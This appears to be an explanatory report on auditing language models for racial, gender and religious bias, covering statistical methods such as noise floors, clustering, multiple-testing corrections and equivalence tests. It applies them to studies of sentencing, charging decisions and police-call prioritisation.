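Setting a model's temperature (the control for how randomly it picks words) to zero does not reliably remove the noise. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran 9,346 pairs of emergency-department cases through five models at temperature zero, with the versions in each pair differing in the patient's gender and first name. This is a medical audit about gender, but its results show why an auditor needs both the noise floor and the direction. The gap below, calculated from their flip rates and ratios, is the share of pairs in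 which the model rated the woman as less urgent minus the share in which it rated the man as less urgent.

| Model | Flip rate | Gap against women | Flip rate without name, age or gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | +4.4 points | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | +1.7 points | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | +0.5 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | −0.5 points | 13.5% |
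| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | −1.8 points | 63.5% |

Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but DeepSeek had the largest gap. For the last column, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both versions, which should have made the texts identical. Three of the models still changed their answers about as often as before, or more often, so much of their flip rate was probably noise. DeepSeek's changes had gone against women more than twice as often as against men, but they split evenly between the sexes once those details were removed. The direction of its changes is therefore strong evidence of bias, even though its flip rate is almost none.

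Young and Matthews conclude that all five models responded to gender more than chance would explain. They measured noise directly for Gemini alone, by running identical texts twice on a different server from the main test, and 2 of 499 answers changed. The last column suggests that this low rate doesn't apply to the other models, but that column is also an imperfect measure of noise, because a case without an age may be harder to classify. An auditor should rerun the full text on the same model and server as the main audit.

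Even a flip rate above this floor may not be due to the identity cue, because models also react to trivial edits. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 919 medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender was switched, and 14.1% when one sentence was reworded instead. A second experiment tested two Llama models on three medical decisions with four kinds of edit, which gave 24 combinations. In 14 of these, the edit had more effect than rerunning the prompt, but in 12 of those 14 its effect was not clearly greater than that of a paraphrase.

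The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the identity cue does, because more rewording can flip more decisions. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of reworded text from 5% to 60%, the flip rate for two of the three decisions rose from 5% or 6% to 13% or 14%. A name audit can use a simpler comparison, replacing a name with another from the same group. When Young and Matthews did this with names of the same race and gender, DeepSeek changed 9.9% of its answers, in nearly equal numbers in each direction.

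Paraphrasing can alter a text's meaning, especially in legal or medical writing, where a small change of wording may affect how credible someone sounds. Such changes raise the baseline and make a real effect harder to detect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a null result doesn't rule out a real effect, only that any effect couldn't be distinguished from the baseline.

A small flip rate can also hide a consistent effect. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", a measure of how likely the model was to give that answer, by about 0.5. One answer was usually so much more probable than the other that a shift of this size did not change the model's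 choice. An auditor can detect such shifts if the software reveals the probability of each answer.

### Repeated runs are not extra cases

Running each file many times averages out some of the noise, but it does not create new files. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering one question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise. In Miller's notation, adapted to an audit with n files and K runs of each version:

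variance of the gap = (variance between files + rerun variance / K) / n

In the benefits audit, the total variance was 0.119. If both names are equally noisy, the 8% noise floor implies a rerun variance of about 0.08, which leaves 0.039 for real differences between files in the effect of the name. If the auditor now runs every version 25 times and the gap stays at 3 points, counting the results as 10,000 separate pairs gives a standard error of 0.35 points and an interval of 2.3 to 3.7. The formula gives a standard error of 1.0 and an interval of 1.0 to 5.0. The extra runs narrow the interval enough to exclude zero, but even unlimited runs would leave the standard error at about 1.0, so reducing it further would require more files.

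A variance of 0.039 between files means a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, much larger than the average gap of 3. The name might have a strong effect in a minority of files and hardly any in the rest. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, found a similar pattern among employers. Across three experiments with invented job applications, the standard deviation of the gap between employers averaged roughly twice the mean gap. They could estimate this variation only because each employer had received at least two applications from each group. An auditor of a language model can do the same by running each name at least twice per file.

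Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In the earlier benefits-referral example, the model recommended an investigation in 60 of 100 runs for Washington and 52 of 100 for Becker. At temperature zero it would probably recommend an investigation for both every time, and the 8-point gap would disappear. If the figures had been 52 and 48, the same setting could have turned a 4-point gap into a 100-point one. Miller advises using answer probabilities where they are available and averaging repeated runs where they are not. However, an audit should use temperature zero if the agency will run the model that way.

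Auditors with several names or prompts usually estimate the gap with a regression:

Y(i, v, r) = α(i) + β × Black(v) + ε(i, v, r)

Y is the model's answer for file i, version v and run r, coded 1 for an investigation and 0 for none. Black(v) is 1 for the Black-named version and 0 for the white-named one, so β is the counterfactual gap. α(i) is a case fixed effect, a separate baseline for each file that accounts for everything the two versions share. ε is the error term, which covers the remaining variation. With equal numbers of runs for each version, β is exactly the average difference within files, which is 0.03 in the benefits audit.

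Random intercepts are an alternative to fixed effects. The regression treats the baselines as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's spread, rather than estimating each baseline separately. An auditor can add random intercepts for names as well as files, since all results for one name share that name's peculiarities. Vohra and Ravikiran used them for the base text, the pair of first name and surname, and the set of applicants that a model ranked together.

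Neither method fully solves the problem of repeated runs, because the effect of the name can differ between files, and all 25 runs of a file share that file's effect. Clustered standard errors allow for this by adding up the deviations within each file before squaring them:

clustered standard error = (1/N) × √[ Σ over files (Σ over pairs in the file (difference − gap))² ]

N is the number of pairs, counting every run. The standard error grows if all the pairs in a file deviate in the same direction, because unrelated deviations would mostly cancel out. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error. *LLMs on Trial* combines fixed effects with standard errors clustered by court document. Clustering works poorly with only a dozen or so files, even if the auditor runs each one many times.

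These intervals apply only to the prompt the auditor used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the choice of prompt and temperature adds variance that does not shrink as the number of texts grows. It cites a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues in which 31% of hypotheses tested with labels from leading models led to a wrong conclusion under some choices of model and prompt. The benefits office could keep its interval as long as it used the same prompt, but it would have to repeat the audit if it changed the prompt.

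### Many tests at once

When there is no real effect, one test in twenty will still be significant at the 5% level. The names experiment in Törnberg (2026), *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, involved 2,964 tests, so about 148 would have been significant even if no name had any effect.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that an auditor reports as significant. Suppose the benefits office tests six pairs of groups, and the Washington and Becker result is one of them. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of (rank/6) × 0.05:

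| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.0167 | No |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.0250 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.0333 | No |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.0417 | No |
| 6 | 0.270 | 0.0500 | No |

The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, here the third smallest, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. The second smallest therefore counts even though it is above its own limit. Four results would be significant without a correction, and only one with Bonferroni.

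Correcting for multiple tests matters most when real disparities are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tests involve a real disparity, and an uncorrected audit with a 5% significance threshold detects 80% of those. It finds 16 real disparities and about 49 false ones, so about three quarters of its findings are wrong. Kline and Walters simulated a regulator who investigates every employer with a p-value below 0.01, and most of the accusations were against employers who did not discriminate.

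Auditors have to choose their set of tests in advance. An auditor who runs 60 comparisons and reports only the six most striking still has to correct for all 60.

Some audits ask only whether a model has more significant results than chance would produce. *LLMs on Trial* uses a binomial count test for this, which it calls a Bernoulli test. It checks 96 values of personal and procedural labels for each model, so chance alone would produce 96 × 0.05, or 4.8, significant results on average. The probability of at least k is:

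P(k or more) = Σ from j = k to 96 of [ C(96, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(96−j) ]

C(96, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of 96. Ten or more significant results would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so ten would be fairly good evidence that at least some labels affect the model, but it wouldn't show which ones.

It also assumes that the tests are independent. That is doubtful when they all use the same model and largely the same court documents, because an unusual set of documents could affect many results together. In an extreme case, the 96 tests might form 12 groups of eight, with identical results within each group. The average number of false alarms would still be 4.8, but the probability of ten or more would rise from 2% to about 12%. An auditor can avoid this assumption by shuffling the labels within each document many times, repeating all 96 tests on each shuffled set and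 counting the significant results.

### Showing that a model has no important bias

The benefits audit did not find a significant gap, but it had little chance of finding one. Its statistical power, the probability of detecting a real gap of a given size, was only about 41% for a gap of 3 points. Auditors usually aim for 80%, which requires roughly this many pairs:

pairs needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × flip rate / gap²

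The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a flip rate of 12%, detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 1,050 pairs. Detecting a gap one-third that size takes nine times as many, or about 9,400. An agency that handles 100,000 cases a year might well care about a 1-point gap, since it would mean 1,000 more people flagged each year if all the claimants had Black-sounding names instead of white-sounding ones.

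An equivalence test can provide evidence that any gap is small. The auditor chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside it. The interval is 90% because the method uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. In the benefits audit, the 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points. This extends beyond a margin of 2 points either way, so the audit has not shown that the model treats the names nearly alike. It has also not shown that the model treats them differently, by the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. If 9,400 pairs had given a gap of 0.2 points with the same flip rate, the interval would run from −0.4 to 0.8, inside even a 1-point margin.

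The auditor has to set the margin before seeing the results, because a wide enough margin would contain any interval. The choice is partly a legal and political judgement about how much unequal treatment is tolerable. Vohra and Ravikiran avoided that judgement by basing their margin on the disparities published in an earlier study, which let them test whether effects of that size recurred. Their test doesn't establish that a smaller gap is acceptable.

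An auditor can check whether the analysis works by planting a disparity of known size. The auditor could take the two runs of the Washington files, where the text is identical and the true gap is zero, and change 12 answers in one run from "don't investigate" to "investigate". The analysis should then find a gap about 3 points larger than before. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the code or the statistics. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their triage rankings. They estimated the disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and the disparity of 0.25 as 0.19. Their estimates for 0.10 and 0.05 were 0.08 and 0.03, but both intervals included zero, so their analysis could not reliably detect disparities that small.

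To check whether the model detected the identity cue, the auditor needs a question whose answer should change with the cue, because planting a disparity in the answers does not test this. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. To check for false alarms, Yang and colleagues also raised the patient's age by one year, which should not affect the answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which looks for changes in a model's behaviour over time, similarly compares two samples from the same model to confirm that its method detects no change when there is none.

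### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes refuse to answer or reply in a form that the auditor's software can't read. Dropping these responses is harmless if they are few and unrelated to what the answer would have been, but a model may be most likely to refuse when the answer would look prejudiced.

Suppose the model refuses to answer for Washington in 20 of the 30 files where it would otherwise have investigated only him. If the auditor drops those pairs, 380 remain, with 10 changes against Washington and 18 against Becker. The gap is now −2.1 points, so the model appears to favour the Black-named claimant.

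A safer approach is to calculate the gap twice, counting every missing answer first as a recommendation to investigate and then as a recommendation not to. Here that gives +3 and −2 points, so the audit can't establish even the direction of the gap. A difference in refusal rates is also a finding, because if the model refuses in 5% of Washington's files and none of Becker's, and the office sends refused cases to a caseworker, people with names like Washington's may wait longer for a decision.

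The amount of missing data varies widely. Vohra and Ravikiran could not read 0.4% of answers after one retry. In Törnberg's names experiment, 16 of the 19 models answered nearly everything, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers only 69.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 80.0% and GLM-4.5-Air 82.0%. Törnberg dropped the missing answers and correctly argues that this biases the results only if refusals are related to the outcome. The paper attributes the missing answers to safety filters that blocked questions about negative traits and to models having trouble with the required format. Safety filters are the greater concern, because they might react differently to different names. Reporting the share of missing answers separately for each group and question would show whether they did.

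## Does a defendant's race or religion change what a model recommends in a criminal case?

Two large audits have tested this on real criminal files. In an audit of Chinese sentencing, most models gave different sentences when the defendant's ethnicity changed, but not all in the same direction. In an audit of American charging decisions, an older ChatGPT model treated Black and White arrestees almost identically, but it recommended prosecution in most cases, including some with obvious legal problems.

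### Sentencing in Chinese cases

*LLMs on Trial* uses a dataset called JudiFair, which starts from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. Legal experts drew up 65 labels, such as the defendant's ethnicity, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values, and combining every value with every judgment gives 177,100 versions. Usually one sentence states the value outright, so "Defendant is Han Chinese" becomes "Defendant is from an ethnic minority". The researchers prompted the model to act as a judge, give a sentence in months, and assume that any sentencing factor missing from the file, such as remorse, does not exist. They left out crimes for which a label is legally relevant, such as bribery when the label is the defendant's occupation.

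The study tested 16 models, 15 of them at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 12 and 39 of the 65 labels had a significant effect on the sentence at the 10% level, and for 14 of the 15 models the total was more than chance would explain. The labels also cover details such as the judge's savings and the season of the crime, so these totals give little information about ethnicity or religion.

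The separate results for each label are more useful. The table covers 12 of the 15 models and converts the regression coefficients into approximate percentages. A dash means no significant effect at the 10% level.

| Model | Minority defendant, compared with Han | Female defendant, compared with male |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo | −13% | +8% |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | −13% | +7% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | −12% | +11% |
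| Qwen2.5 7B | −10% | +11% |
| GLM 4 Flash | −9% | +6% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | −6% | +4% |
| GLM 4 | +2% | −3% |
| LFM 7B | +4% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | – | −4% |
| Phi 4 | – | −3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – |
| Mistral Small 3 | – | – |

Ethnicity had a significant effect in eight of the 12 models, while chance alone would produce about one. Six of the eight gave minority defendants shorter sentences. The other two gave them longer sentences, but these effects were smaller and would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

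However, the direction of the ethnicity effect is doubtful. The six models that gave minorities shorter sentences are exactly the six that gave women longer ones, yet the main text of *LLMs on Trial* says that women generally received more lenient treatment. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the groups for both gender and ethnicity when they analysed these six models. If so, all nine models with a gender effect favoured women, which would match the text, and all eight models with an ethnicity effect were harsher on minorities. This is only a guess, and the models may really differ. The results are good evidence that ethnicity affects many models' sentences, but which group it favours will remain uncertain until someone checks the raw outputs.

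The victim's ethnicity had a more consistent effect. Eight models gave sentences that were 2% to 8% longer when the victim belonged to a minority. JudiFair changes one person at a time, so it can't show whether this effect also depends on the defendant's ethnicity.

The evidence on the defendant's religion is much weaker. Religion had a significant effect in four of the 12 models. Compared with atheists, Muslims received sentences about 1% longer from GLM 4 Flash and 2% longer from Phi 4, but 5% shorter from LFM 7B. LFM 7B also gave shorter sentences to Buddhists and Christians, and Llama 3.1 8B gave shorter ones to Buddhists. Of the 36 comparisons (three religions in 12 models), seven were significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce three or four. Three of the seven came from LFM 7B and used the same atheist baseline, so they aren't independent of each other.

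In some models, the judge's religion had a larger effect than the defendant's. Describing the judge as Muslim made recommended sentences 9% longer in Mistral Small 3 and 10% shorter in Nova Micro. Since the model plays the judge in these prompts, the judge's religion may work partly as an instruction about what kind of person to imitate.

### How far the sentences were from the real ones

The models' sentences differed from the real courts' sentences by an average of 65 months, or more than five years. The average percentage error was 219%. A sentence that is too short can't be wrong by more than 100%, so some of the models' sentences must have been far too long. Short real sentences inflate this figure, because giving two years where the court gave six months counts as a 300% error.

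These errors are much larger than the effect of ethnicity. If that effect were 10%, it would change a five-year sentence by six months. It would still be harmful because it would fall on the same group every time, but removing it would leave the court with a tool whose recommendations were wrong by years.

The researchers also tested whether errors were larger for some groups than for others, which they call imbalanced inaccuracy. In their example, a model gives men 100 months and women 200 when the real sentence is 150 for both. This model is biased, but its inaccuracy is balanced because its errors are equally large for men and women.

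Each judgment has only one real sentence, so the researchers have to measure error by comparing the model's sentences for both the Han and the minority version with it. If a model's sentences are generally too long, it will look more accurate for whichever group it treats more leniently. That seems to have happened here. In Gemini Flash 1.5, for example, changing the defendant from Han to minority shortened the sentence by 12% and reduced the average error by about seven months. The difference in error is mostly the same finding as the bias result, rather than separate evidence that the model is less accurate for one group.

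The third measure, inconsistency, is the share of documents in which the sentence changes when a label changes, a flip rate averaged over all the labels. The paper reports the average at temperature zero as both "over 15%" and about 18%, but the researchers' figures for the 15 models average 20.6%. Leaving out the least consistent model, LFM 40B, gives 17.9%, and also leaving out DeepSeek R1-32B gives 15.0%, so the three averages may cover different sets of models. None of them separates the effect of the labels from the noise floor. At temperature 1, inconsistency ranged from 28% to 84%, and fewer labels had significant effects. The researchers suggest that randomness can hide bias and that it may reduce bias, but the first explanation is more plausible.

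*LLMs on Trial* also reports that more accurate models had a larger number of biased labels. The researchers suggest that models learn the prejudices in real judgments along with the patterns that make them accurate. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the average error in months and the number of biased labels is −0.70, but it depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had by far the largest errors and the fewest biased labels. Without that model, the correlation weakens to −0.42 and is no longer significant (p is about 0.14). LFM 40B was also the noisiest model, and noise makes bias harder to detect. The finding is too fragile to justify avoiding accurate models. The researchers did not find that newer or larger models were less biased, or that Chinese or American models had a consistent advantage.

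*JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turns the same dataset and statistics into an open-source toolkit. A user connects a model, and the toolkit runs the cases, fits the regressions and displays the three measures. The user can also add labels, so a court could test a cue that JudiFair lacks. Xue and colleagues demonstrate the toolkit on three models, but their results are identical to those in *LLMs on Trial* and so don't independently confirm that paper's findings.

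Anyone who uses the toolkit should look at individual labels as well as the total number of biased ones. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemini Flash 1.5 both have 30 biased labels, but the defendant's ethnicity had no significant effect on the sentences Qwen recommended and changed Gemini's by 12%.

### Charging decisions in American cases

Prosecutors decide whether to charge someone, and companies already sell AI tools that draft charges and supporting memos. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, tested how a general-purpose model would do this work. They randomly chose 20 police reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City about shoplifting or drug cases that had ended in an arrest. They made 15 versions of each report with a Black man's name for the suspect and 15 with a White man's name. They also stated the suspect's race and gender, as real police reports do, and kept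 everyone else's names the same in both groups.

For a second set of reports, the researchers added a legal flaw to each of the 20 cases. They used four prompts, a short and a detailed one for a prosecutor and the same for a defence lawyer. With each prompt, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a memo and a score for how strongly the case favoured prosecution, on a 100-point scale where a score above 50 favours filing charges. They ran every combination 30 times, which produced over 140,000 memos.

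The model scored White arrestees 0.31 to 0.45 points higher than Black arrestees, depending on the regression, so it recommended prosecuting them very slightly more strongly. Only one of the three estimates was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. In the simplest regression, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 points higher for Black arrestees to 1.2 points higher for White arrestees. Race had no significant effect on how much a legal flaw lowered the score.

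Pulvino and colleagues estimate that the audit could reliably detect gaps as small as 0.9 to 2.5 points, depending on how much the scores vary. This is enough to rule out a large average gap for these reports. But the audit used only 20 reports, and the standard errors aren't clustered by report, so the intervals may be too narrow.

Pulvino and colleagues offer several explanations for finding no clear racial gap. OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid one, or the model may have favored prosecution so strongly that race made no difference. They also suggest that an older model may not have had enough "resolution" to pick up a subtle signal such as a name, so newer models could show more racial bias. The last explanation doesn't fit this experiment well, because the reports stated the suspect's race and at least one prompt told the model to repeat it in its answer. Stating race openly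 might instead have made the model more careful, but the researchers saw no noticeable difference when they left race and gender out.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, so the result mainly describes what one model did in the past. It may not apply even to other models from the same company, because JudiFair found large differences between models from the same developer. GLM 4 gave minority defendants slightly longer sentences, while GLM 4 Flash gave them sentences 9% shorter. Ethnicity had a strong effect on Qwen2.5 7B but no significant effect on the 72B version. A prosecutor's office would have to test the model it intends to use, and test it again after an update.

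The two audits also differ in too many other ways for one to confirm or contradict the other. "Ethnic minority" in China covers dozens of groups, and JudiFair's wording doesn't specify which one the defendant belongs to, so a model might respond quite differently to a Uyghur defendant and a Zhuang one. The American audit compares two specific groups and combines names with explicit labels. In one audit the model recommends a sentence, and in the other it advises on whether to charge someone. Neither audit tests dialect.

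Together, the audits suggest that changing a defendant's group can change a model's recommendation by a meaningful amount, but researchers have to test each model and setting to find out whether it does and in which direction. The evidence does not show that language models in general are harsher on minority defendants, or that they treat defendants equally.

### A lean towards prosecution

Pulvino and colleagues expected to find racial bias but instead found what they call a default bias, a tendency to favour one outcome whatever the facts of the case. A matched-pair audit can't detect this because it measures the difference between the scores for two versions of a file, and a bias that adds 20 points to both doesn't change that difference. To detect it, an auditor needs cases where the right answer is known or where a change in the facts should change the recommendation.

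The average score was above 50 in almost every condition, and above 70 for the original reports. The case of a high-school student caught with a marijuana vape averaged 68.5, and that of a person accused of shoplifting $13 of goods averaged 70.9. Many American prosecutors would dismiss such cases or send them to a diversion programme, an alternative to prosecution that may involve treatment or counselling.

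The added flaws are a better test because they should lower the score. Eight reports received a minor flaw, such as a small inconsistency, four received a moderate flaw, such as evidence that may be unreliable, and the other eight received a severe flaw, such as the police identifying the wrong suspect. The table gives the average change in score, calculated from the regression coefficients.

| Prompt | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
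|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, defence | −4.0 | −5.8 | −35.2 |
| Detailed, prosecutor | −4.1 | −6.1 | −31.7 |
| Short, defence | −1.8 | −1.2 | −15.0 |
| Short, prosecutor | −2.5 | −2.6 | −27.7 |

The model responded to severe flaws, but not reliably. In one report, the police stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public pavement, and found one or two grams of crack cocaine in a search. The search was probably unlawful, so a court might well exclude the drugs as evidence. The model recommended prosecution anyway, citing the seriousness of the offence. In another memo, it predicted that prosecutors would file charges, even though it also wrote that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

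When a memo mentioned a legal problem, the average score was 45, but the model still recommended prosecution in 36% of these cases. The researchers identified these memos by searching for keywords, including "accused" and "weak". A lawyer might use "accused" in a memo about a sound case, so the 36% probably includes some cases whose memos mentioned no legal problem.

Pulvino and colleagues describe the lean as "unwavering", which is too strong. A severe flaw lowered the score substantially, by about 30 points, and minor flaws shouldn't affect the decision much. The researchers also didn't ask prosecutors to score the same reports. Every case had led to an arrest, so many of the original reports may have contained enough evidence for a charge. In those cases, a high score would be a reasonable assessment of the evidence.

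In the defence prompts, the model had to say what a defence lawyer should expect the prosecutor to do, so a high score may be a realistic prediction rather than a sign that the model sided with the prosecutor. Scores were about 11 points higher with the short prompts, but those prompts also used a different scale and, at least in the prosecutor's version, offered only charging or dismissal, not diversion. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came from giving the model less detail.

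The strongest evidence of a harmful tendency towards severity is that the model sometimes recommended prosecution despite an unlawful search or a missing element of the crime. The sentences models gave in JudiFair may show a similar tendency, since some were several times longer than the real courts' sentences. But neither audit establishes how common this tendency is in current models.

### How an equal lean can widen a racial gap

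A model that pushes every case towards prosecution can increase racial disparities even if it ignores race completely, because the police don't arrest every group at the same rate. For each group:

charges per resident = arrests per resident × share of arrests charged

If prosecutors charge the same share of arrests in both groups, the difference between the groups is:

difference in charges per resident = share charged × (arrests per resident in A − arrests per resident in B)

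Charging a higher share of the people arrested therefore widens the difference between groups in the number of people charged. For example, in two invented groups of 10,000 residents each, the police arrest 300 people from group A and 100 from group B for minor offences. If prosecutors charge half of those arrested in each group, they charge 150 people from A and 50 from B, a difference of 100. If they adopt a tool that leads them to charge 80%, they charge 240 and 80, and the difference grows to 160, while the ratio stays at three to one.

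The ratio can also get worse if prosecutors had been correcting for unequal policing. For example, police might arrest people from group A on weaker evidence, and prosecutors might respond by charging only 40% of them, compared with 60% of those from group B.

| | Charged in A | Charged in B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors correct for weak arrests | 120 | 60 | 60 | 2 to 1 |
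| Tool leads them to charge 80% of each group | 240 | 80 | 160 | 3 to 1 |

Pulvino and colleagues cite research suggesting that some state prosecutors offset earlier disparities in this way when they know about them. A tool that missed weak evidence could undo that correction, and a name-swap audit would still show a counterfactual gap of zero.

How much this would happen in practice depends on whether prosecutors follow the tool. Pulvino and colleagues cite studies in which automated advice influenced pilots and judges, but they didn't test prosecutors. An office could find out by having some prosecutors review cases with the tool and others without it, then comparing the share of each group's arrests that they charge.

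## Do descriptions of race or religion change how police calls and asylum claims are classified?

Descriptions of race or religion do change how models classify police calls, but mainly when the facts don't make the right priority clear. Guey and colleagues found that a racial or religious cue hardly changed how models classified violence in progress. The cue had a much larger effect on calls about an abandoned bag or a man standing around, sometimes leading to a faster response and sometimes to a slower one. For asylum claims, researchers have designed a suitable audit but have published only placeholder results.

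### The police-call audit

Guey and colleagues wrote two versions of each of 15 emergency calls, five about religious appearance, five about race and five about gender. In the religion pairs, one version mentions a turban, hijab, kufi (a brimless cap) or Muslim name, and the other has no religious cue. In the race pairs, the caller either describes the suspect as a Black man or doesn't mention race. The gender pairs compare a woman with a man. They ran each version through each of 11 models 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, collecting 19,800 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

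The priority scale runs from OMEGA (1) to ECHO (5). Between them, ALPHA covers non-urgent follow-up, BRAVO covers past crimes and possible dangers that nobody witnessed, and DELTA is for calls that need officers immediately.

Six of the calls describe violence in progress, such as a street fight or a hostage-taking. The models almost always answered DELTA to these, whatever the caller said about the person. The mean absolute shift, which ignores direction, was 0.015 of a level for these six calls and 0.207 for the other nine. The audit measured 330 shifts, one for each combination of call, model and language. The cue moved the priority by half a level or more in 34 of them, all from those nine calls.

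Religious appearance had the largest mean absolute shift, at 0.193 levels, followed by gender at 0.117 and race at 0.082. Each category includes two of the violent calls, which lower its average.

### Calls where the cue made a difference

The table gives the average signed shift across the 11 models. A positive number means the cue raised the priority. An asterisk marks results that Guey and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level.

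| Call | Added cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man leaves a backpack at a subway station | Muslim appearance or name | +0.385* | +0.227* |
| A man with a backpack stands near a monument for 30 minutes | Muslim appearance or name | −0.233* | −0.261* |
| A man follows the caller for several blocks | "Black man" | −0.220* | −0.110 |
| A drunk man harasses people outside a bar | "Black man" | +0.116* | +0.062 |
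| A neighbour saw someone steal a bicycle | "Black man" | −0.029 | +0.022 |

The clearest escalation is in the abandoned bag call. With the religious cue, nine of the 11 models gave the call a higher priority in English, and eight did in Mandarin. A shift of 0.385 is equivalent to moving 385 of every 1,000 such calls up one level. If they moved from BRAVO to DELTA, officers would immediately go after a man who may only have forgotten his bag. This escalation fits a stereotype that links Muslims with terrorism.

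In the monument call, the same kind of cue lowered the average priority, largely because of two models. Claude's priority fell by 1.667 levels in English and by 2 in Mandarin, and DeepSeek's fell by 1.533 in Mandarin. Without those two models, the Mandarin average changes from −0.261 to about +0.07. Without Claude, the English average shrinks from −0.233 to about −0.09. Most models therefore barely reacted to the cue or raised the priority slightly.

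Guey and colleagues did not establish why the cue affected Claude's response so strongly. Claude's training may have made it less likely to treat Muslims as a threat. It may also have treated the call as motivated by the man's religion, since he was only standing there. But he was also only standing there in the version without the cue, and Claude gave that call a priority up to two levels higher. The audit has no correct answers to compare the priorities with, so it cannot establish which one was right.

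When the caller had been followed home, describing the man as Black made the models treat the call as less urgent. Seven of the 11 lowered the priority in English. DeepSeek (−1.133), MiniMax (−0.533) and GPT-5.2 (−0.500) account for about 90% of the average shift. A lower priority makes police less likely to confront the man, but also leaves a frightened caller waiting longer. The extra description in that version probably doesn't explain the result, because it should make a call more useful to police.

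Guey and colleagues conclude that racial cues reduce urgency, and they say research has found the opposite among human dispatchers. Their conclusion is too general because it relies on one call. In the call about the drunk man, racial cues led five models to raise the priority in English and none to lower it. Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for racial bias, but they acknowledge that they can't tell from their data.

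### Why ambiguous cases leave room for a cue

Suppose a model is choosing between BRAVO and DELTA. Let x be how strongly the facts favour DELTA and c be the push from the identity cue. A common way to model such a choice is:

P(DELTA) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + c))

If the facts are evenly balanced, x is 0, and a push of 0.5 raises the probability of DELTA from 50% to 62%. If the facts strongly favour DELTA, with x at 4, the same push raises it from 98.2% to 98.9%. The counterfactual gap is 12 percentage points in the first case and less than one in the second, although the cue has the same influence on the model. The near-zero shifts for stabbings and hostage-takings therefore don't show that the models ignore race and religion in those calls, because the facts may outweigh their influence.

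The audit used temperature zero, so a small influence could change every answer to one call and none to another. This may be why the shifts vary so much from model to model. It is a weaker explanation for Claude's two-level drop, because a small influence would have to move the answer across two boundaries between levels.

When a text leaves out something the model needs, the model may also fill the gap with what it has learned about the group. According to Wang and colleagues, BBQ, an older fairness benchmark, tests whether models rely on stereotypes when a text gives too little information, and whether stereotypes override the right answer when the text gives enough.

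Human dispatchers also have more trouble with unclear calls. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers accurately classified 93% of in-progress calls but 83% of other calls. In another study they cite, 46% of real calls were DELTA, so the average effect over ordinary calls would probably be smaller than the effect on unclear ones.

Guey and colleagues seem to have grouped the calls after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence for this pattern. They first describe six calls with almost no shift and then point out that all six involve violence in progress. The line between these calls and the ambiguous ones is also debatable. They count the drunk man as an ambiguous case, but he is harassing people during the call, and their definition of DELTA includes potentially violent suspects. Still, chance would rarely make the six violent calls the six with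 the smallest shifts, because there are 5,005 ways to choose six calls from 15.

### How much the police-call results can support

Each category has five calls, only three of them ambiguous, so the results depend heavily on the particular stories. The religion calls include an abandoned bag and a man with a backpack near a monument, which can both bring terrorism to mind. The race calls include a stolen bicycle and a drunk man. Religion may have produced larger shifts because of these stories rather than because models are more biased about religion than about race. Guey and colleagues offer two other explanations, that developers have worked harder to reduce racial bias and that a turban or hijab is a more specific signal than the words "Black man". An auditor could separate these explanations by putting every racial and religious cue into every call.

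The religious cues also differ from one another. Guey and colleagues treat turbans as Islamic dress, but many men who wear them are Sikh, and a model might associate turbans with Sikhism.

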